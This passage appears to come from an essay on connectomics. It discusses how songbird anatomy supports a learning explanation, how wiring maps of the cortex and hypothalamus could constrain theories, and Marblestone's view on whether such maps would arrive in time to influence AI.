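The anatomy therefore supports a specific explanation of how the bird connects a good result with the variation that caused it. The simulation doesn't prove that real synapses work this way, but if the two kinds of input had not been where the explanation predicts, that would have been evidence against it.

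If local circuits in the cortex repeat, a map of a modest piece of tissue might provide many of the constraints needed to reverse-engineer it. In the hypothalamus, a piece missing from the map could contain an entire drive. Zador argues in *Brain Wiring through the Genomic Bottleneck* that cheaper maps based on DNA sequencing technology could help uncover the compressed rules by which genes produce connections. Those rules might explain the starting state of the cortex and shorten the list of special cases below it.

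A wiring map would probably reduce the work on drives more predictably than the work on the cortex, because much of the work on drives is finding out what connects to what. For the cortex, a map could quickly rule out wrong theories but could not supply a right one that nobody has thought of. Marblestone thinks a project on this scale could matter within about ten years, but only with a very large push. He accepts that if AI transforms research much sooner than that, the maps will arrive too late to have much influence on how people build AI.
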